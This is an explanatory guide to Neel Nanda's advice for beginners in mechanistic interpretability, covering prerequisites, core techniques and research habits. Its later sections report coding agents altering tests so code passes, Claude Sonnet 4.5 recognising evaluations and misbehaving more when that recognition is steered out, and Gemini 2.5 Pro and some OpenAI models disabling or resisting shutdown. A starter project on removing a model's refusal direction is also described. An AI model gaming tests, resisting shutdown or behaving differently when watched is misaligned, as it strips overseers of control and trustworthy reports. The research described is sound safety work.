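# Neel Nanda's advice for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability who have no machine-learning background

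## What Nanda claims, and whom his advice is for

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their output by studying their internals. Engineers do not write the rules a network follows. They choose a design, feed it enormous amounts of data and let an automatic procedure repeatedly adjust the network's numbers to improve its output. The resulting network works, but the people who built it mostly cannot say why. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has written guides for newcomers since 2022, compared the field to biology in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that training, like evolution, produces something intricate that nobody designed to be readable, so researchers have to examine it afterwards to learn how it works.

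Mechanistic interpretability researchers look at two sets of numbers in a model. The weights, also called parameters, are learned during training and stay the same whatever the user types. A large language model has billions of them. The activations are the intermediate results the model computes as it processes an input, so they change with every prompt. Anyone who has downloaded a model can read all of these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

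Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each of the model's layers in turn reads from this stream and adds its result back. After the last layer, the list for the final token determines the prediction. Since all the layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, it is a natural place for researchers to examine what the model is computing and to change it.

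In his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda gives the example of finding where a language model retrieves the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model continues with "Paris". Looking at the activations for this prompt alone doesn't help much, because they also encode routine information, such as that the text is in English, that a city should come next, and that the next word needs a capital letter. So the researcher also runs "The Colosseum is in", which requires the same routine information and differs only in the landmark. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen layer replaces the residual stream with the values saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those values carried the information about the landmark. Repeating this layer by layer gives a rough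 map of where the model retrieves the fact.

Even this simple test can mislead a researcher who looks only at the probability of "Paris". If three parts of the model each contribute a share of the answer, swapping in one of them alone barely changes that probability, and the researcher may conclude that none of the three matters. Nanda recommends using the logarithm of the probability, which shows each part's contribution separately.

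What counts as mechanistic interpretability is a matter of taste, and Nanda's taste has loosened. In a February 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, he likened the field to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form, and said he held himself to an "extremely high standard" of understanding. His current working definition, from *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025), is any approach to understanding a model that uses its internals. This excludes work that looks only at inputs and outputs, and work that uses the internals for another purpose, such as changing a model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors including Nanda, similarly speaks of understanding "computational mechanisms" in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals.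 When a reader asked Nanda whether "mechanistic" requires a causal explanation, he replied that the meaning had drifted, and that he now treats the use of internals and the rigour of the evidence as separate questions.

The looser definition helps beginners because a small project that answers one question about one model counts as part of the field. The shift also means that older teaching material goes out of date quickly. Nanda and seven colleagues announced a change of direction for their team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar turn towards present-day safety work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers still disagree on some basic questions. In October 2026 IBTimes UK reported, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability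 company Goodfire now considers most individual neurons readable, and that Nanda disagrees.

### The adviser and his guides

Nanda has a mathematics degree from Cambridge and no PhD. He spent a gap year on three AI safety internships, none of which he much enjoyed, and then became roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team, under Chris Olah, whose work on image models had drawn him to the subject. After some independent research, he joined DeepMind in 2023 as an individual researcher. The team's lead stepped down a few months later and Nanda took over, "kind of" by accident, as he told 80,000 Hours in the second part of the interview. By then he had supervised about 50 junior researchers, and the best reason to listen to him is that he has watched a lot of beginners make mistakes.

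It is also a reason for some caution, because the beginners he watches most closely are the ones he picked, and he concedes in the same interview that he filters for a certain kind of person. He attributes his own success mostly to luck and timing, since he arrived when the field was tiny and a newcomer could quickly become one of its most experienced people. He also didn't take the route he now recommends to others, but entered the field as an employee, alongside some of the people who were inventing it.

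Nanda also has a plainer bias, because he made much of what he recommends, including the software library TransformerLens, a long glossary and hours of video. In the 2025 guide, he calls his enthusiasm for the field "incredibly biased" and apologises for linking so often to his own work, which he says he knows best. He also invites readers to apply to his own stream (a mentor's group) in MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior researchers with mentors. He says on his website that MATS is the main way he mentors people. None of this makes his advice wrong, but the advice is not a neutral survey of the options.

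The guides date from 2022 and 2025. In 2022 Nanda and Jess Smith published a list of the mathematics, programming and machine learning that a beginner needs. On 25 December 2022 Nanda added a set of concrete steps for getting started, which refer readers to that list, and at about the same time a collection of 200 open problems for them to try. In July 2024 he marked the collection as fairly out of date. His 2025 guide, last revised in full on 2 September of that year, replaces the December 2022 steps, and in December 2025 he updated it with links to his team's new direction. The 2025 guide should take precedence where it disagrees with the earlier steps, but nothing in it really replaces the list of prerequisites.

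### An "unusually easy" field

In the 2025 guide, Nanda claims that mechanistic interpretability is "an unusually easy field to learn about on your own". He gives three reasons: there is a lot of teaching material, the work does not need too much computing power, and the feedback loops are short, so learners soon find out whether something they tried worked. His claim is only about learning the field on your own. "Unusually" implies a comparison, presumably with the rest of machine learning, so each reason has to favour this field over neighbouring ones.

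The teaching material is the easiest reason to accept. A person studying alone has nobody to say what to learn next or to mark exercises. Callum McDougall's tutorials, the main set in the field, make up for a fair part of this by including exercises and solutions. The supply of material has also clearly grown since December 2022, when Nanda apologised that hardly anyone else was making any on transformers. Language models have since become usable tutors, and he told 80,000 Hours that lowering the barriers to entering a field is one of the things they do very well. He is probably right, but they help beginners in every technical subject, so they cannot be what makes this one *unusually* easy.

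Interpretability differs most starkly from ordinary machine learning in how much compute it needs. Training a leading language model means repeating the nudge described above trillions of times, on what Nanda called, in the first part of the 80,000 Hours interview, "ungodly amounts of GPUs" (the processors that do the arithmetic). Someone who wants to study how such models learn at full scale needs an employer with a data centre, but someone who wants to interpret a model can download one that is already trained. The Eiffel Tower experiment needs only short runs: one to save the values, one for comparison, and one with the swap for each layer tested.

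Beginners need only modest computing power, but the cost has risen as the models worth studying have grown. In December 2022 Nanda estimated that a free online notebook could handle models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with a little over 300 million parameters. By 2025 he was warning that the free option becomes very constraining in the long run, and that beginners should learn to rent a GPU.

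Short feedback loops matter for a related reason. A commenter under the 2025 guide points out that inexperience nearly always costs extra money in a large training run, and that the long wait between attempts limits how many experiments fit into a week or two. Failures are also hard to diagnose. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that ordinary software usually produces an error message when it breaks, whereas a botched training run "just performs bad". In interpretability, he said in his talk, he can form a hypothesis, run an experiment and get feedback "within minutes". Someone with no supervisor has to learn much of the subject from experiments, and can learn more by running thirty in an afternoon than by running one.

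This reason is weaker than it first looks, because a fast result can still mislead. Nanda says in the same talk that it is "so, so easy to trick yourself" into a beautiful story about a model that is really doing something dull, and he counts this among the main traps in the field. His remedy is collaborators who will point it out, but someone learning alone has none. Feedback is also fast only for some skills. A beginner finds out within minutes or hours whether the code runs and what the plot looks like, but Nanda himself says it may take months to learn whether the project was worth doing. The short feedback loops therefore help most with the early, mechanical part of the craft.

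### What the reader must already know

The 2025 guide has a condition near the top of its first stage that is easy to skim past. Nanda writes it for people who already know "basic Python and introductory ML concepts", ML being machine learning. Someone who can program and is comfortable with mathematics but has never trained a model meets half of that condition. The guide's best-known piece of timing, at most a month on the basics before starting small research projects, therefore does not start on that person's first day. (The month is a full-time one, too. Nanda puts it at around 200 working hours.)

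The 2022 material is more candid about this. Its first step is to learn the general prerequisites, and the test of having done so is to write and train a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Nanda and Smith list the prerequisites as linear algebra above all, then basic probability, enough calculus to follow how training adjusts the weights, Python and its numerical tools, a rough grounding in machine learning, and finally a detailed understanding of the transformer. They add that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required", and their list does cover much less than a degree, but most of it is university mathematics and practical programming. A physicist or a software engineer will already know a good part of it, while somebody who stopped at school mathematics could well need longer to learn it than to do everything Nanda schedules afterwards.

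Several of his more encouraging remarks are also about people who are new to mechanistic interpretability but may already know machine learning. He told one commenter that many applicants to his MATS stream who are "totally new to mech interp" try a small project over a weekend. He also writes that such people can often publish at a top conference within a few months of joining his stream. He does not say how many of them were also new to machine learning.

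### Learning, publishing and getting hired

The word "accessible" tends to cover three different claims about this field, and Nanda's support for them is uneven.

Nanda's actual claim is that it is easy to *start learning*, and this takes little time to check. In his talk, he suggests that about 20 hours is enough for someone to get a meaningful sense of whether they enjoy the work. Readers without the prerequisites have to learn those first, but they can then find out in a few weekends, without changing careers.

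Nanda also makes the stronger claim, with more conditions, that an outsider can *publish* something worthwhile. He told 80,000 Hours that a paper is "kind of a portable credential", which counts the same whether its author wrote it in a famous laboratory or alone, provided that people have time to notice it is good. But he was already telling newcomers in 2022 that good research is a difficult skill and especially hard to acquire without a mentor. His examples of quick publication come from people he selected and then mentored for an hour and a half each week. They are decent evidence that talented beginners can publish quickly with help, but they provide little evidence about beginners working alone.

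The claim that the same outsider can *get hired* does not follow from either of the others, and Nanda does not suggest that it does. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, he explains that the curriculum prepares people for independent research, which is often good enough for academic labs, while most industry labs set a significantly higher bar for engineering. They want people who can work in a huge codebase that hundreds of others are changing at the same time. He says this is hard to learn outside a company that has such a codebase, although an outstanding research record can make up for it. Learning the field cheaply also puts applicants at a slight disadvantage. The commenter who advised beginners to stay away from large training runs added that experience with many GPUs at once is highly sought after in industry, and someone who has learned on small models and a rented processor will not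 have it.

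## Learning the basics and running a first experiment

Nanda advises newcomers to spend the first stage learning just enough to pick up the rest through research projects, then to move on even if the basics feel unfinished. He is happy for part-timers to take longer than a month. His limit of 200 hours comes to 20 weeks at ten hours a week.

A survey by ARENA, a training programme in London, gives some evidence on whether 200 hours is enough. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, wrote the tutorials Nanda recommends. The survey covered the 26 people who finished the course in June 2026. They guessed that working alone would have taken them, on average, 2.6 weeks for the fundamentals of neural networks and 2.4 weeks for transformers and interpretability. At 40 hours a week, that adds up to Nanda's 200 hours. But ARENA picked these people from 571 applicants, and 12 of the 26 had or were working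 towards a doctorate. Even with teachers in the room, some got only about halfway through the interpretability material. However, Nanda prescribes only a few of the chapters the course covers. His limit seems realistic for someone who has the prerequisites and skips as freely as he tells them to.

### The order of study

Linear algebra comes first because a model's activations are lists of numbers, or vectors, and much of what the model does to them is multiplication by matrices. Nanda and Smith particularly emphasise the idea of a basis, which is a choice of coordinates. Rotating the grid on a map gives every town new coordinates without moving any of them. Similarly, a model may represent a concept as a direction that doesn't line up with any one coordinate, so no single number reveals it. Nanda also wants readers to understand singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into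 a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. He recommends the video series *Essence of Linear Algebra* by 3Blue1Brown. He adds only some information theory and optimisation to the other mathematics on the 2022 list, and says that mathematics beyond this is generally not worth the time unless the reader enjoys it.

The next step is to learn PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks. A good first project is the digit-reading network from the 2022 steps, which learns from MNIST, a standard collection of images. Building it involves all the essentials of training. The network takes the 784 brightness values of an image and produces ten scores, one for each digit. The program measures how wrong the scores are, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with more images. The 2025 guide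 leaves this exercise out, but it is still the best test of whether somebody without a machine-learning background is ready to begin the month.

Most of the trouble with PyTorch comes from multiplying arrays of numbers, called tensors, along the wrong dimension. The program may run anyway and return nonsense. Nanda and Smith strongly recommend two tools, einops and einsum, which make the programmer label each dimension.

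The reader then codes a small transformer from scratch, using ARENA's chapter 1.1. In his *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for a weekend hackathon, Nanda estimates that his video tutorial takes an hour and a half and that filling in the accompanying notebook, which includes tests, takes two to eight hours. This exercise matters more in interpretability than in ordinary machine learning, where people can often treat the model as a black box. For example, a researcher who wants to change the residual stream at layer six has to know what that layer reads and writes.

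After that, Nanda counts only the first three sections of ARENA's chapter 1.2 as essential. They cover the software, direct inspection of a model, and activation patching. He also recommends chapter 1.4.1, which covers patching in more depth, and calls the chapter on sparse autoencoders worthwhile. Some of his chapter numbers are out of date. *New ARENA material* (2026) announced that the sparse autoencoder chapter, which he lists as 1.3.2, had become 1.3.3 and 1.4.2, and that a new chapter 1.3.1 covered linear probes. Beginners also need to know one interpretability library well. Nanda suggests TransformerLens for models of up to about nine billion parameters and nnsight for larger ones.

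Nanda wants newcomers to skim most papers and read at least one in full. Reading in full means writing a summary and being able to explain the problem the paper addresses. In 2022 he also told readers to load the model studied in a paper, test the paper's claims as they read, and ask which results looked cherry-picked.

### What the core techniques can show

Nanda regards four techniques as essential. By his test, newcomers know a technique well enough when they can code it on GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model, and explain it correctly to a friend. They can look things up while doing so.

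Activation patching is the swap from the Eiffel Tower example. To measure its effect, a researcher can subtract the model's raw score for "Rome" from its score for "Paris". Suppose the difference is +4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt. If patching one layer in the Colosseum run raises its figure to +2, the patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points, or 75 per cent. Because the researcher changed something inside the model, this is evidence of cause and effect, but only for whatever differs between the two prompts. Copying Eiffel Tower values into the Colosseum run tests whether they are enough to change the answer. The reverse swap tests whether the model needs the original values, which it may not if another part of the model holds the same information.

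A linear probe takes less work but gives weaker evidence. The researcher collects activations for, say, a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones, and trains a simple classifier on them. If *x* is the list of activations, the classifier learns a list of weights *w* and a number *b*, and labels a statement "true" whenever *w · x + b* is above zero. High accuracy on new statements shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. A probe trained only on statements about cities may also have learned something about cities rather than about truth, so a fair test needs statements on another subject. Lindsey says reading activations directly matters because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more.

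Unlike a probe, which finds only what the researcher thought to look for, a sparse autoencoder can find things nobody had in mind. It is a small second network with two halves. The first half converts the activations *x* into a much longer list *f* = ReLU(*Wx + b*), where *W* is a learned matrix and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second half produces an approximation of *x* from *f*. In the basic version, training penalises both the approximation error and the total size of the entries in *f*, so nearly all of them are zero for any given token. With luck, each nonzero entry stands for something a person can name. But the approximation is never perfect, so the autoencoder may miss something that matters.

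Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. Beginners don't need to settle the matter, because Nanda only asks them to use a sparse autoencoder that someone else has trained. He has become less enthusiastic about the method, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" in June 2026.

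To choose a name, the researcher can run a large collection of text through the model and read the maximum-activating examples, the passages that most strongly activate one neuron (or one entry in the autoencoder's list). Nanda suggested this to hackathon participants who wanted to write little code, since his Neuroscope website already shows the top passages for many neurons. But the top passages may all be about baseball even though the neuron also responds, less strongly, to sport in general or to something else entirely. A different collection of text could suggest a different name. *Actionable Interpretability*, a 2026 course at Northeastern University, assigns a paper on an "interpretability illusion" of this kind in BERT, an early Google language model. The researcher should therefore treat the name as a guess and test it by writing new sentences that ought to activate the neuron and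 others that ought not to.

Nanda warns against being a purist about methods. The right first step is often to talk to the model and vary the prompt. This was enough in one project he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in leading models.

### A first experiment: making a model happier

Nanda's suggested exercise is to make a small model write more cheerfully by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its activations. The steps are:

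1. Have a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run each prompt through GPT-2 Small and save the residual stream at a middle layer, such as the sixth of its twelve.
3. Average the happy activations, average the sad ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Add a multiple of the result to the residual stream at the same layer while the model continues some other prompts.
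5. Have a language model rate how happy the continuations are, with and without the addition.

GPT-2 Small represents each token with 768 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two happy prompts give (2, 5) and (4, 5), which average to (3, 5). Two sad prompts give (−1, 4) and (1, 6), which average to (0, 5). Subtracting the sad average from the happy one gives a steering vector of (3, 0). The second number cancels because it averages 5 in both groups. It might encode that the text is in English, which has nothing to do with mood.

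Now the model processes a new prompt and reaches (1, 4). Adding the vector once gives (4, 4), about as far along the first number as the happiest prompt in the set. Adding a tenth of it gives (1.3, 4), which will probably have no visible effect. Adding ten times the vector gives (31, 4), far outside the range of any of the prompts, and the model may well produce gibberish. Nanda tells readers to try many multiples because someone who tries only one may choose a bad one and conclude that steering doesn't work.

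He also warns newcomers to leave out the first token of every prompt, because its activations are often abnormally large. Suppose the second number is 300 at the first token of every prompt and about 5 everywhere else. If the happy prompts are 10 tokens long and the sad ones 12, the first token adds 30 to the happy average and 25 to the sad one. Subtracting the averages then leaves a difference of about 5 that comes purely from length, which is larger than the 3 that comes from mood.

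Nanda's short description doesn't include a control, but the experiment needs one, because any large disturbance changes what a model writes and could change the rating too. The simplest control is a random vector of equal length. In the example, (1.8, 2.4) also has length 3, since 1.8² + 2.4² = 9, and adding it moves the new prompt to (2.8, 6.4). With only two numbers, a random vector will often point partly towards happiness, as this one does. With 768 numbers, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the control works much better in the real model. The result is fairly convincing if adding the happiness vector raises the rating, subtracting it lowers the rating, and several random vectors do neither.

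Reading the continuations is still worthwhile, because a model that repeats "wonderful" fifty times may get a high rating. The prompts are worth checking too. If the happy ones all end in exclamation marks, the vector partly encodes punctuation.

Steering falls outside Nanda's definition of the field, and he lists it only as nice to have, but the exercise introduces a technique that is useful in real research. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

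### What changed between 2022 and 2025

| | December 2022 steps | 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Learn machine-learning basics and train a network on MNIST | Assumes introductory machine learning |
| Coding | At least a third of the time | Mixed with reading throughout, no fixed share |
| When to move on | A test for each step, no overall limit | After a month at most |
| Models | Start small, with about seven billion parameters as the ceiling | GPT-2 Small for exercises, then current open models |
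| Computing power | A free Google Colab notebook | Colab to begin with, then a rented GPU |
| AI help | A passing mention, for plotting code | Constant use as a tutor |

Much of the change reflects a shift in Nanda's aim. In 2022 he wanted newcomers to reverse-engineer small models in detail. He now wants understanding that helps make advanced AI safer, which means working on models that behave more like the ones people use. Better tools have also made larger models accessible to beginners. Through nnsight, they can run some experiments on hosted models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, without owning or renting the hardware.

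Unlike GPT-2, larger chat models need conversations in a particular format, which varies by model family. The wrong format may make the answers only slightly worse, so a researcher can collect a week of spoiled results without noticing. Nanda suggests looking for the documentation and checking that the model reproduces its published test scores.

### Using an AI tutor

Nanda advises readers to give the chatbot the paper or source code they are asking about instead of relying on its training, then explain the idea back in their own words and ask for corrections. Because chatbots tend to flatter the user, he recommends presenting the explanation as someone else's, for instance by saying that a friend wrote it and wants brutally honest feedback. For claims a beginner can't check, he suggests asking several models and having one criticise another's answer. If the models agree, the claim is less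 likely to be invented, but they could still share a mistake.

In September 2025, Nanda named Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5 Thinking. That list is now out of date, and he predicted that the section would date fast. His general advice, to use the best reasoning model available and pay for a subscription if possible, has held up better. McDougall's 2026 announcement doesn't recommend a particular model. The new ARENA website has a sidebar where students can select course material and ask an AI about it, or download the material to use with another AI.

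Nanda tells people working through ARENA to use AI only as a tutor in a browser window and never to copy its code. McDougall used to give similar advice, but in *New ARENA material* he leans towards letting more people use AI to go faster and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He concedes that some of the old reasoning still holds, since working out the exact matrix multiplications teaches people how a transformer works. For a reader with no machine-learning background, Nanda's stricter rule is safer in chapters 1.1 and 1.2, where the point is to learn those multiplications, and McDougall's approach makes more sense after that.

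He also cautions against handing everything to a coding agent. Agents write decent first drafts, but when told to keep improving them, they may alter the tests so that the code passes. In one of the new exercises, students have to work out why a steering experiment failed.

### How beginners lose months

Nanda says academics in particular make the mistake of spending months reading papers before they write any code. Someone who has done this can summarise a dozen papers but has never plotted a model's activations. In a comment on the 2025 guide, one reader admitted to following links until another article recommended doing something else. Morris (2026), in *Zen and the Art of AI Research*, also warns against reading too many papers, and tells researchers to turn to the literature only when they have run out of ideas. That goes too far for a complete newcomer, who may run out of ideas almost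 immediately. Nanda's mixture of broad skimming and one careful reading suits them better.

Endless preparation is harder to recognise because it feels responsible. A beginner who is starting a third mathematics course and can't say which part of a transformer needs it has probably prepared enough. In 2022 Nanda advised moving on when in doubt and coming back when something turned out to be missing. Beginners can also move on too early. His test for the first interpretability tutorial was to understand 80 per cent of the solutions, and someone who understands almost none should go back a step.

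Others spend several evenings installing drivers, comparing cloud providers or building elaborate infrastructure for experiments they haven't tried yet, and still have no output from a model. Nanda told the hackathon participants, "Do not get involved in tech setup!" He had them copy his TransformerLens demonstration into a free Colab notebook, where the main software is already installed. His 2022 rules of thumb were that a beginner needs a better notebook when the free one runs out of memory, and a dedicated machine when a piece of code takes more than an hour to run.

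## From practice projects to real research

Nanda wants newcomers to start doing research within a month, and he expects their early attempts to be poor. In the second stage of the 2025 guide, which lasts two to four weeks, they do mini-projects of one to five days each and throw most of them away. In the third stage, they work in sprints of one or two weeks and begin to care whether a project matters.

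Nanda asks newcomers to spend at least an hour after each mini-project reviewing what worked, what failed and what they would do differently. After a sprint, they must also decide whether to continue, and the default is to move on unless the project is going really well. People who have spent two weeks on an idea usually want to rescue it, and can always think of another experiment that might help. But Nanda also warns newcomers against switching ideas so quickly that they never learn to get past an obstacle.

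### Which skills to practise first

Nanda divides research into four phases. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, they experiment on the model without a firm hypothesis to find out which questions are worth asking. Once they have a specific hypothesis, they test it in the understanding phase. In distillation, they write up the result so that others can check it. Nanda tells beginners to concentrate on exploration and understanding, because those phases mostly use skills that can be practiced with quick feedback.

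| Time until feedback | Skills | When to work on them |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting one result | From the first mini-project |
| Days | Grasping the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up | Mini-projects, with most writing left for sprints |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to give up; spotting bad ideas early | Sprints |
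| Months | Coming up with good ideas | Gradually; borrow ideas until then |

Nanda tells beginners to "cheat" at coming up with ideas by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor, because feedback on ideas comes much more slowly than feedback on code. A beginner who runs ten experiments a day finds out about 200 times in a working month whether the code did what they intended, but if it takes three months to find out that an idea was poor, they get that feedback only four times a year.

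Nanda calls the slow skills research taste, meaning the intuitions that help people pick good ideas and predict which ones will work. Novices often become very confident in an idea before they have learned to lose confidence in bad ones. He thinks it is useful to be badly wrong once or twice, especially when the mistake takes up only a few days. He also suggests a faster exercise, which is to read a paper's introduction, predict its methods and results, and then read on to compare. Once the sprints begin, he has people spend an hour writing down at least 20 ideas. He then suggests they ask themselves, for the best few, how surprised they would be if a month's work produced nothing interesting.

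### When nothing works

Exploration unsettles people who are used to having a plan. Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on, so confusion doesn't mean the project is failing. But he advises beginners to change their approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and says they can pick another problem after two or three dead ends. In the third stage, he allows five hours before they change approach and two days before they seriously consider dropping the project.

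People who feel stuck usually need more observations. They can read the model's output, change the prompt, train a probe, or set a five-minute timer and list possible explanations. Before any experiment that will take over half an hour, Nanda also advises them to look for a quicker way to learn the same thing.

A project by two of Neel Nanda's MATS scholars, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, shows how exploration can lead to a hypothesis. Nanda, Smith and colleagues describe it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The pair wanted to find out what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length before answering, so they compared the reasoning model's next-token predictions with those of the original model. The predictions mostly agreed, but differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to check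 its work. The original model could also backtrack quite well if someone supplied the "Wait". The scholars guessed that it was able to backtrack but couldn't identify when to do so. They tested this by having the original model write the answer while the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

### A starter project: what makes a model refuse?

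Chat models usually refuse requests such as help making a weapon. The 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which Nanda co-wrote, traced this behaviour to one direction in the activations. He suggests repeating the result on another model, which is fairly easy because newcomers can reuse the paper's data. Applying the method to a new concept is harder.

The researcher finds the direction much as in the happiness exercise, by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, then scales the result to length 1 to get a vector *r*. To remove this direction from an activation *x*, the program calculates *x* − (*x · r*)*r*. For example, if *r* is (0.6, 0.8) and *x* is (5, 10), then *x · r* is 11. Subtracting 11*r* from *x* leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which is *x* without its component along *r*.

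The hypothesis is that *r* controls refusal in the new model. If so, removing *r* from every layer should make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, and adding *r* should make it refuse harmless ones. The researcher should write down both predictions before running the experiments, because a correct prediction is much stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards.

Suppose the model normally refuses 94 of 100 harmful requests, but only 9 after *r* is removed. This result looks exciting, which Nanda considers a reason to be suspicious. He argues that most true results are dull, while a fair number of false ones are exciting. Imagine that 40 of a beginner's first 100 results are true and 60 are false, and that 4 of the true ones and 18 of the false ones look exciting. Then only 4 of the 22 exciting results are true, or about 18 per cent, compared with 40 per cent of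 all results. Researchers have produced plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

Nanda's advice at this point is to spend five minutes listing ways the hypothesis could be false, then turn them into experiments. In this project there are at least three:

- **The change may have broken the model.** Gibberish contains no refusal, so a program that searches for "I can't help" will count it as an answer. The researcher should read the output, try some ordinary questions and repeat the test with random directions. Professionals have made this mistake too. The original paper on RMU, a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, credited a meaningful steering vector, but later work found that a random one did just as well if it was large enough to break the model.
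- **The direction may only reflect alarming words.** A question about how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless but sounds violent. If the activations for such questions are as high along *r* as those for harmful requests, and the model answers them anyway, *r* may be tracking vocabulary.
- **The direction may represent harm instead of refusal.** Removing either could stop the model refusing, so the main experiment can't tell them apart. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying, can help. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that jailbroken models often still register internally that a request is harmful. If *r* stays high when a jailbreak works, it probably represents harm.

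An AI assistant can write this code quickly, and Nanda thinks it is a mistake not to use one as a core part of research coding. In September 2025 he preferred Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, to the more independent agent Claude Code because the AI's code was easier to read in Cursor. If the AI's first draft of the code has a lot of bugs, he recommends reading it properly or starting again. Before writing up a result, he wants people to rewrite by hand any key experiment that an AI mostly wrote. Here that means little more than the formula and the code that counts refusals, and a mistake in that count could create the whole effect.

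Coding agents have improved a lot since then, but a newcomer still has to decide whether to trust their results. Chenhao Tan wrote in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the bottleneck had already moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. Tan's system checks whether the agent followed its plan, whether its experiments can be reproduced, and whether the findings generalise.

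A mini-project can end there. If it merits a write-up, Nanda recommends building that around one to three claims and drafting the abstract first, then an outline, the introduction and the figures. The write-up should include what failed, and randomly chosen outputs as well as striking ones. He values a careful inconclusive result over a poorly supported positive one. The evidence needed also depends on the claim. A researcher who recommends *r* as a way to control a model has to show that it works better than changing the model's instructions, while one explaining how the model refuses mainly needs predictions that come true.

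### Three fads

In 2022, Nanda advised newcomers to study tiny models and circuits (groups of components that together perform a task). In his July 2024 talk *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2024), he still described the field's job as learning to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside models. A little over a year later, he listed three popular kinds of work as fads in his guide, including some of his own.

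Nanda has studied toy models trained on simple algorithms. One did modular addition, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. He worked out from its weights that it had learned a method using Fourier transforms and trigonometry. He discussed the paper on AXRP, and told 80,000 Hours that the work helped persuade him that people might eventually understand everything important in a model. He now thinks the main lesson, that such models are sometimes interpretable, is well established, and he doubts that finer details will carry over to real language models.

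Plain circuit-finding had a different problem. Many of the components it found had no single clear meaning, so a list of them explained less than people had hoped. The best-known example of circuit-finding, the 2022 IOI paper, studied how GPT-2 Small works out that "Mary" should complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It identified the attention heads responsible (parts of the model that move information between tokens), but it wasn't clear what to do next. Now that there are many similar papers, Nanda wants a circuit to reveal something deeper about the model. He still recommends learning activation patching, and is more hopeful about attribution graphs, which trace influence between components that are easier to interpret.

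Nanda's criticism of sparse autoencoders is limited to incremental work, such as small design improvements or applying them to a task just to see what happens. His team spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to make the approximation more accurate without using more entries. Nanda, Smith and colleagues now say they couldn't tell how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The method did help people discover things they weren't looking for, including signals for whether a model recognises a person or place, and Nanda still recommends it for that purpose.

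### The pragmatic turn

Nanda gave up on ambitious reverse engineering partly because of these disappointments and partly because he came to believe that models contain some understandable structure and a very long tail of messy rules of thumb. A researcher can often ignore the tail when explaining one behaviour, but not when trying to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. Some models also compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component was doing. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance of it being a "medium big deal".

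The approach Nanda's team announced in December 2025 starts from a safety problem. The researcher picks a long-term goal, which the team calls a North Star, and a proxy task for measuring progress towards it on today's models. The researcher then tries the simplest methods first.

In the team's leading example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in some of the company's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, which would have produced the same rise. Nanda and his colleagues doubt this, but they say it is important to check.

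The team's second example is the self-preservation project, which didn't require studying the model's internals. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown program. The team read its written reasoning, and it seemed confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied. But in follow-up work by the research group Palisade, some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

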